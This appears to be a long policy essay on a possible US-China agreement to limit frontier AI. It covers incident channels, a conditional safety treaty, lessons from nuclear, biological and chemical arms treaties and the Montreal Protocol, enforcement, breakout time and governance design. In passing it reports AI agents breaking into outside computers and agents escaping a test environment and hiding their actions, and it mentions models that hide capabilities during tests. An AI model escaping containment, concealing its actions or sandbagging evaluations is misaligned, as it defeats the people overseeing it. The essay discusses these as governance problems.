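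Xi faces no comparable vote, but he still has to consider the army, the security services and officials who want China to become self-sufficient. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its enemies. An agreement to keep humans involved would slow those decisions by design, so commanders on both sides may resist it.

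### What counts as an incident or a threshold

The incident channel has no published definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune compares it with the 1963 hotline, which worked because both superpowers understood what a nuclear incident looked like, but no such understanding exists for AI.

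The break-in at Hugging Face shows the difficulty. American AI agents attacked mainly American companies, so the US government could call it a domestic crime. China could answer that the same failure might have hit a Chinese bank, and that it needed to know at once. A warning would have been urgent in that case, because Chinese officials might have mistaken the attack for a deliberate act by the US government. Bessent says the dialogue is partly meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and this seems the best starting point for a definition. Each side could promise to warn the other within hours whenever an AI system run by someone in its territory gets into computers in the other's territory without human instructions.

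Thresholds are harder to agree on because they determine which country has to stop. A country about to cross one has a reason to call the test unfair, and its rival has a reason to argue that the country has already crossed it. States would therefore do better to agree on the tests before they know who will fail first.

### The objection to a duopoly

A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out the other 191 UN members. The Tribune warns that a dialogue between the two about stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. Smaller states would live with the consequences of a failure but would have had no say in defining incidents or thresholds, and no way to check what the two powers told them.

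India, which hosted a global AI summit in February, worries mainly that AI governance could make the present gap between countries permanent, and has argued this consistently. It prefers flexible rules that suit local needs, according to The Daily Jagran. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains, but has not joined WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation. The leaders behind the Call for Control accept part of India's argument, since they want stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

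China has appealed to the same feeling. In July Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". China gives up little by supporting the UN while the United States opposes global rules, and it wins friends among countries that fear being left behind. China may be sincere, but nobody has seen what it would do if the United States agreed to such rules.

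Some smaller states also have influence. In late November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, as Sada El-Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill that would tighten limits on selling chip-making equipment to China, and said that export controls were his own country's decision. The United States and China could not build a regime that tracked chips from the factory without Dutch cooperation.

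The United States and China could still agree on limits first and let other countries join on equal terms, with the same access to test results and a say in later changes. This would answer much of the objection, as long as the first deal did not give the two founders a permanent right to build AI systems that everyone else is barred from building.

### Public opinion and other forces for agreement

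Both presidents say that AI is dangerous and that people must stay in charge of it, and neither would gain from a catastrophe. They have met three times this year and get on well. According to NDTV, their officials agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship and, by the Chinese account, to cooperate more on AI. The two governments will at least have contacts to call if another serious incident happens.

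Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who helped propose deterrence by sabotage and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. An elected politician is now making a demand close to MIRI's, but one member is far from a majority.

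Public opinion has had some effect on Trump. The Tribune describes "mounting pressure for safeguards" in the United States. He responded by announcing an "AI Force" and promising to appoint an AI czar, but not by limiting what companies may build. In the example, voters who punished a president for racing would lower the value of winning. If that value fell from +10 to +5, racing against a state that held back would be worthwhile only at a risk below 4.8%.

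Worried voters don't necessarily want a treaty, however. Someone can fear both AI and a China that has better AI, and a politician can address both fears by promising tough rules for companies and a bigger lead over China. National laws give voters something visible much sooner than an international negotiation does. Public pressure is likely to be strongest after an accident, when governments may be in a hurry and blame each other. A draft treaty that both sides had already studied would be useful then.

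### A treaty that waits for warning signs

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is today might still agree on what to do if the danger grows. In late 2024 the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. The parties, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training in their countries once AI came too close to escaping human control. Companies could continue such training until then. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended for companies that find dangerous capabilities in their models.

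A conditional treaty suits the two-state example well. A government that puts the risk at 2% will not hold back today, but it could promise to do so if agreed tests showed that the risk was far higher. It would expect never to have to act on that promise. A more worried government could sign the same treaty because it expected the tests to show a high risk. The governments would also complete the negotiation, which might take years, before the emergency.

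The proposal would have the public AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere decide when AI is too close to escaping control, because these institutes know how to test models and are independent of the companies. But they belong to governments, and a government that is ahead in the AI race may pressure its own institute. Joint decisions by evaluators from several countries would be safer, though slower.

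The proposal would also let developers build more general AI if they could show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, which it gives as the limit accepted for nuclear reactors. A model at that limit would carry a risk of about 0.1% over fifty years. Fifty such models running throughout, with independent risks, would carry a combined risk of about 4.9%, so the limit should apply to all models together. But nobody can measure so small a risk. Even if past behaviour were a fair guide, a developer would need 150,000 years of safe operation, in total across all copies of the model, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

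The main objection is that the warning may come too late. Even by the proposal's own account, another advance like the transformer might lead to human-level AI after a few months of training. The treaty works only if a warning sign appears in time, evaluators recognise it, governments accept their judgement, and every party stops. If each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 41%. Models that recognise tests and hide what they can do would lower that chance further.

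The summer's incidents in effect tested this objection. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory wrote that all existing AI was far below the level at which people might lose control of it. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hid what they were doing. Twenty governments saw such incidents as a reason for international oversight, while Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Because governments had not agreed beforehand on what would count as a warning sign, each could decide for itself what the incidents meant.

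A treaty could reduce the danger of a late warning by responding in stages, with the first steps needing no sign at all. For example:

| Warning sign | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| None | Register large data centres, let inspectors practise, and agree on tests |
| An AI agent gets into outside computers without human instructions | Warn the other parties within hours and stop testing that model until its developer has isolated it better |
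| A model can copy itself and evade people who try to remove it | Start no larger training runs until evaluators from several countries accept the safeguards |
| Evaluators cannot rule out that the next model could defeat attempts to stop it | Halt all frontier training |

The early steps would require much less of governments than a halt, and they would let inspectors know where the chips were before a halt was needed. But governments that don't expect the later stages to happen would find the early steps the hardest part to accept, because inspections reveal secrets from the first day.

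Even under a well-drafted conditional treaty, each state still has to decide whether to stop when the warning comes. If superintelligence then seems only months away, winning may look more valuable than ever, and each government will wonder again whether its rival will stop. Years of inspections and smaller steps taken on time would give each government some reason to believe that its rival will.

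## Enforcing an agreement and keeping it for decades

An agreement on AI would have to outlast almost every politician who negotiated it. States have tried for decades to control dangerous technologies by treaty, and the results range from near-complete success to violation through a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

### Five earlier attempts

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the authority was running, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A rival is unlikely to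 accept inspections now in return for a promise that the leading country will give something up later, so an AI agreement would need both sides to give something up at every step.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has done much better. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the others promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspectors, in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today only nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT could succeed despite these four failures, but a ban on superintelligence has to work every time if a single one can kill everyone, as MIRI believes.

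A ban without inspections mostly restrains states that would have complied anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

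The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 does have inspectors. Its members have declared 97 production facilities, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over the weapons it declared, but inspectors later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. Even good inspections can therefore achieve little if a powerful ally of the offender can block punishment.

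The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the clearest success. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits it with halting 99% of the world's production of ozone-damaging chemicals. Only 46 countries ratified it at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, which gave countries an economic reason to join. Members began with modest limits and tightened them later, an approach that IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) calls "start and strengthen".

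AI has something in common with each case, but the differences mostly make it harder to control.

| Earlier case | How AI is similar | How AI is different |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | One country leads and its main rival is close behind | Private companies own most of the technology |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The key material is scarce and comes from few suppliers | Better methods reduce the need for chips, but nobody can make a bomb without nuclear material |
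| Biological Weapons Convention | The same research can help or harm, and small sites are easy to hide | The largest training runs still need big data centres |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors must enter ordinary businesses | Most armies no longer valued chemical weapons much, but they want AI |
| Montreal Protocol | A few producers matter most, and the harm reaches everyone | Companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals, and anyone can test the air for cheating |

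The last difference is that scientists can detect emissions of a banned gas by sampling the atmosphere, without anyone's permission, while a secret training run leaves no trace in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

### Do treaties work in general?

Famous treaties are a poor sample of all treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every study that measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 such studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then put the results of the 82 better studies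 on a common scale and combined them statistically.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour increased. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

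Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries seemed to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Treaties' effects were largest around signing, much smaller after ratification and absent once the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that treaties work partly by changing what governments regard as normal.

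These results favor a small US-China agreement with real penalties over a broad UN declaration. But the study left out treaties between two countries, which include most of the Cold War's nuclear agreements. Averages can also hide a great success like the Montreal Protocol, which belongs to a group of treaties with no measurable effect overall. And inspections may matter more than the study suggests, because countries must detect a violation before they can punish it.

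### Rewards, sanctions and force

A coalition led by the United States and China would first try to make membership attractive. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, with technical help and a smaller share of the monitoring costs for poorer countries. Members would refuse to import AI services from outsiders, which would also protect their own companies from competitors that saved money by ignoring safety.

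Outsiders would also get no advanced chips and no equipment to make them. Their existing chips would slowly wear out, but better training methods could more than make up for the loss. If a tenth of a country's chips failed every year and training methods became three times as efficient, the largest model the country could train would still grow about 2.7-fold a year, in today's terms. Denying chips to outsiders therefore works for decades only if the coalition also slows research.

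Some researchers might move abroad to continue banned work. MIRI's draft would apply its research ban to people from member states wherever they went, so those who moved would risk arrest. Paying former AI developers to do safer research would also make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

If a country still pursued superintelligence, members would impose trade sanctions and visa bans, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. The attacker would need credible evidence, would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory or try to change the government. Members would promise not to retaliate against a strike that met these requirements.

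Iran has been through nearly all of these steps. The UN imposed sanctions, and a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of its uranium centrifuges around 2010. A 2015 agreement limited the programme in return for relief from most of the sanctions, but it didn't last. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Each step delayed the programme, but sanctions took years to have an effect, and a large training run can finish within 100 days. So the coalition would have to act much faster, or much earlier, while a country was still collecting chips.

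All this works best against a country that depends on the coalition for trade, and badly against the coalition's founders. In the draft, the United States and China must both agree before their council can find a violation or call for sanctions, so either could block a case against itself. The other founder could then only threaten to resume its own development or sabotage its rival's project.

### When the offender has nuclear weapons

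Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iran's nuclear sites came under attack in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and nobody has made a comparable attack on the nuclear programme of a country that did. Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and both founders of the coalition could all threaten nuclear retaliation for a strike on a data centre.

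The draft's promise not to retaliate would offer little protection here, because countries outside the agreement would not have made it and a member whose data centres had been attacked might not keep it. Even a successful strike can backfire. Many historians think the 1981 attack pushed Iraq into the larger secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later.

A simple calculation shows how hard the decision would be. Let *q* be the chance that the intelligence about a project is right, *s* the chance that a strike stops it, and *p* the chance that the project would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Let *w* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *e* the chance that such a war is itself an existential catastrophe. A strike improves humanity's chance of survival only if

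*qsp* > *we*.

Suppose *q* is 70%, *s* is 50%, *w* is 30% and *e* is 5%. The strike then adds 1.5 percentage points of risk whatever the value of *p*. If *p* is 30%, it also removes 10.5 points, so it looks justified, but if *p* is 3%, it removes only about 1 point and total risk rises. The decision therefore depends on *p*, the probability experts disagree about most.

The first result should also worry anyone who supports strikes. The formula counts only humanity's survival, so it can justify a 30% chance of a war that kills hundreds of millions. A government convinced that a rival's project would end the world might reason this way, and it could be wrong about the rival, the project or the danger.

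Scher and colleagues mention three ways to stop a project without missiles: switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's registered chips, licences that several countries must keep renewing, and data centres in third countries that could seize the chips. These would make war less likely, but only if engineers could make them secure and both powers accepted that a rival could disable part of their economy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that such tools will not be available, in which case a great power's main reason to comply is the damage cheating would do to its reputation.

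### Breakout time

A coalition can respond to a violation only if it has enough breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons an agreement needs to build what the agreement forbids. Under MIRI's draft, chips stay in place to run permitted models, so a government that expelled the inspectors would already have the buildings, electricity and chips for a large training run. If the coalition had instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

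Suppose that superintelligence would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, and that a state uses a million H100s at half speed. The length of the training run then depends on how fast methods have improved since the agreement began:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Breakout at once | Breakout after two years | Breakout after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.3 years | 2.8 years | 10 months |
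| Threefold | 6.3 years | 8 months | 10 days |
| Sixfold | 6.3 years | 2 months | 7 hours |

Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, and a state would also need time to replace slow cables and prepare the run. But breakouts would clearly get faster if the chips remain and research continues, and one that would at first take years could later take days. The top row uses the slower rate that might follow a 90% cut in research computing, and it shows how much limits on research could delay a breakout.

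*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem mathematically, with a leader and a follower. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, so if the follower secretly resumed development after two years, it would reach the leader's level in 5.7 months.

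Each side in the model will pay for inspections only up to the value it places on the agreement. The less time there is to respond to a secret breakout, the more inspection is needed to deter one. In Gan's main example, the cost becomes too high once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement too expensive from the start. Matching safety research on both sides, which inspectors can confirm, extends the agreement to 25.5 months.

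All of these periods are far shorter than the five-year pause in *AI 2040*, let alone fifty years. The numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real United States and China. They also depend on chips continuing to accumulate, so an agreement that limited the production of new chips could lengthen these periods or remove the time limit altogether. Limiting production would be expensive, but a long pause may require it.

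### Who would decide

MIRI has published two designs for the body in charge. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China form an Executive Council and invite other countries to join it. A technical body does the daily work under a director whom the council appoints. The draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets up an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled partly on the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. All its members meet every year. They elect ten of the fifteen members of its council, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats but have no veto.

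| Decision | US-China council | UN-style agency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | Both founders must agree | A majority decides |
| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | Both founders must agree | A majority of the council decides |
| Urgent change to a limit | The director acts at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both founders approve | The director acts at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves |

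The US-China council has a serious flaw, because either country could veto an inspection of a site on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, since an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another state is awkward.

The UN-style agency gives no member a veto, so it runs into Baruch's problem. If ten members attended a vote, six could order an inspection of an American or Chinese military site, which neither power is likely to accept. As a compromise, each founder could have the right to order a fixed number of inspections a year in the other's territory without anyone's approval. The present draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

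Both designs can change a limit quickly. If methods improve sixfold a year, they improve by about 16% in thirty days, so the council could keep up with steady progress by voting once a month. The emergency power matters more after a sudden discovery, when the council might otherwise spend weeks arguing while somebody trained a dangerous model. But the stricter limit lapses if the members cannot agree, even if the danger is real. It would be safer to keep the limit until the council voted to lift it, with a right of appeal to stop the director abusing the power.

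Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not sign an AI agreement. It is not a party to the NPT either, yet it lets IAEA inspectors in under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

### The dangers of the regime itself

An organisation able to stop anyone from building superintelligence could also do great harm. Bostrom warns that better tools for social control could help despots survive rebellions, and that people who expect somebody to record everything they do may become timid and conventional. A world government would also have what he calls a "single point of failure". If a bad ideology or special interest captured it, there might be no other country left to show that a different way was better.

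Bostrom also sees benefits, including less crime, fewer wars and lower military spending, and he does not say whether they outweigh the risks. His most extreme proposal, constant surveillance of everyone, is meant for technologies that let one person destroy a city. He is less sure that watching citizens would help prevent a race between states. A regime for frontier AI could start by watching chips and several thousand researchers. It would need to watch ordinary people only once home computers became dangerous, so its threat to freedom would grow with time.

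Governments could abuse it long before then. An authoritarian state might turn the research controls against its critics, or accuse a neighbour of hiding chips as an excuse to attack. MIRI's draft gives some protection by offering asylum to whistleblowers and requiring the council to review every attack. But the council can condemn an attack only if both founders agree, so neither founder has much to fear from a review of its own attacks. The technical body can also allow training runs above the limit when it considers them safe, which could let the two founders quietly approve projects for themselves that nobody else may attempt.

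Scher and colleagues reply, as they do about research limits, that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. They add that governments already restrict nuclear research, inspect sensitive sites and spy on people, and that narrow powers shared between countries would be easier to keep in check. Like the research limits, these powers would be hard to justify if superintelligence turned out to be far off or impossible.

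The danger also depends on how long the regime lasts. The regime in an earlier example cut the risk of existential catastrophe from about 12% to 3%. A 0.2% chance each year that somebody turned it into a permanent dictatorship would add about 2 percentage points of risk over ten years, but about 9.5 over fifty, which would cancel the whole benefit.

The benefits lost by delaying AI also grow with time. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent 1% of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. An extra 0.07% chance of extinction would lead to the same expected number of deaths, so even a small reduction in that risk would justify the delay. But if AI could prevent 20% of deaths, a fifty-year delay would lead to 600 million such deaths, equal to a 7% chance of extinction. This comparison leaves out future generations,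 whose existence depends on humanity's survival, and people who give them much weight will accept a longer delay. It also leaves out poverty. If AI raised economic growth by one percentage point a year, the world economy would be 64% larger after fifty years than it would otherwise be.

### Lasting fifty years

Treaties can last for decades. The NPT has been in force for 56 years, the Biological Weapons Convention for 51 and the Montreal Protocol for nearly four decades. But each has many members and can survive the loss of one, whereas an AI agreement would probably collapse if either the United States or China left.

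American governments often leave agreements that their predecessors made. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and a treaty on medium-range missiles with Russia in 2019, citing Russian violations. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the country has also left the Paris climate agreement twice, most recently on 27 January 2026. An AI agreement would need both the United States and China to stay in, and twelve new American presidential terms will begin before December 2076. If each term brought a 5% chance of the United States leaving, it would have a 54% chance of staying in throughout. At 10% per term, that chance would fall to 28%.

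Governments still insist on a right to leave, and may refuse to sign without one. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw with 90 days' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests. Finke suggests four months for AI, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took that long. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly bought enough chips to compete.

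MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would solve the breakout problem if the departing state complied, but a superpower that wanted to leave because it no longer trusted the agreement would be unlikely to give up its data centres first. The requirement might also deter it from signing at all.

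The agreement would also have to keep up with new technology. Nobody has ever amended the NPT, whose members adapt it at conferences every five years. MIRI proposes a conference every three years and thinks even that may be too slow. The Montreal Protocol has the most useful rule here, because a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without another ratification. An AI agreement could adjust compute thresholds the same way.

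### Deciding when to stop

Supporters of a pause rarely want it to be permanent, but they have said little about how it should end. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Such conditions matter more for AI, because members would be giving up something valuable every year. A government that could not see how the agreement would end might refuse to sign it, or sign and later break it.

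A fixed end date is easy to understand and check. But companies would spend the last years before it preparing to race, and AI might be no safer when the limits ended. A panel of experts could decide instead, based on the state of safety research. Its judgement would be better informed but easier to dispute, and companies with billions at stake would try to influence it. Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would last for a fixed period, and an organisation created at the start would use that time to work out the conditions for safe development. Members could then raise the compute limit in steps, which would let them stop again if something went wrong.

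Scher and colleagues suggest conditions of their own:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single project, which the whole world can monitor, goes ahead with caution.

Leaders could add further conditions on unemployment, concentration of power and the risk of war. These aims are sensible but would be hard to apply. Researchers can build a track record only on systems weaker than superintelligence, and success with those may not carry over. Experts may never agree, since even forecasters who spent eight weeks debating the risk barely changed their minds. Each extra condition also gives somebody another reason to keep the ban in place. The agreement fails to protect anyone if its conditions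 are too loose, and may become permanent by accident if they are too strict.

### Building it in stages

Few governments would accept all this at once, so Scher and colleagues describe one way to build up to it:

| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1. First steps | The two presidents renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals; both countries begin to track chips |
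| 2. Regular contact | Officials exchange confidential yearly reports on their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs |
| 3. Limits and trials | The two countries negotiate a ban on the largest runs and test ways to check it |
| 4. The agreement | The ban, inspections and research limits take effect, and other countries join |
| 5. Safety work | Researchers use the time to solve alignment, and governments prepare for the social effects |
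| 6. Superintelligence | The world builds it once people know how to do so safely |

The current dialogue and planned incident channel between the United States and China belong to the first two stages. Once the agreement took effect, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding all the smaller clusters might take two years, although the draft requires them to be registered within 120 days.

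Starting small follows the example of the Montreal Protocol, and each stage would give both sides some evidence about whether the other keeps its word. The danger is that governments stop after the easy stages. Those stages don't prevent anyone from building superintelligence, but leaders could cite them as proof that they were dealing with the problem.

Negotiations can also take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of on-and-off talks to agree on the nuclear arms treaty they signed in 1991. If talks on limiting AI began in 2027 and took as long, they would end in 2036, later than many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore recommends that governments start by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI everywhere. Governments could begin registering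 chips, training inspectors and drafting laws while they still disagreed about whether to order a halt.
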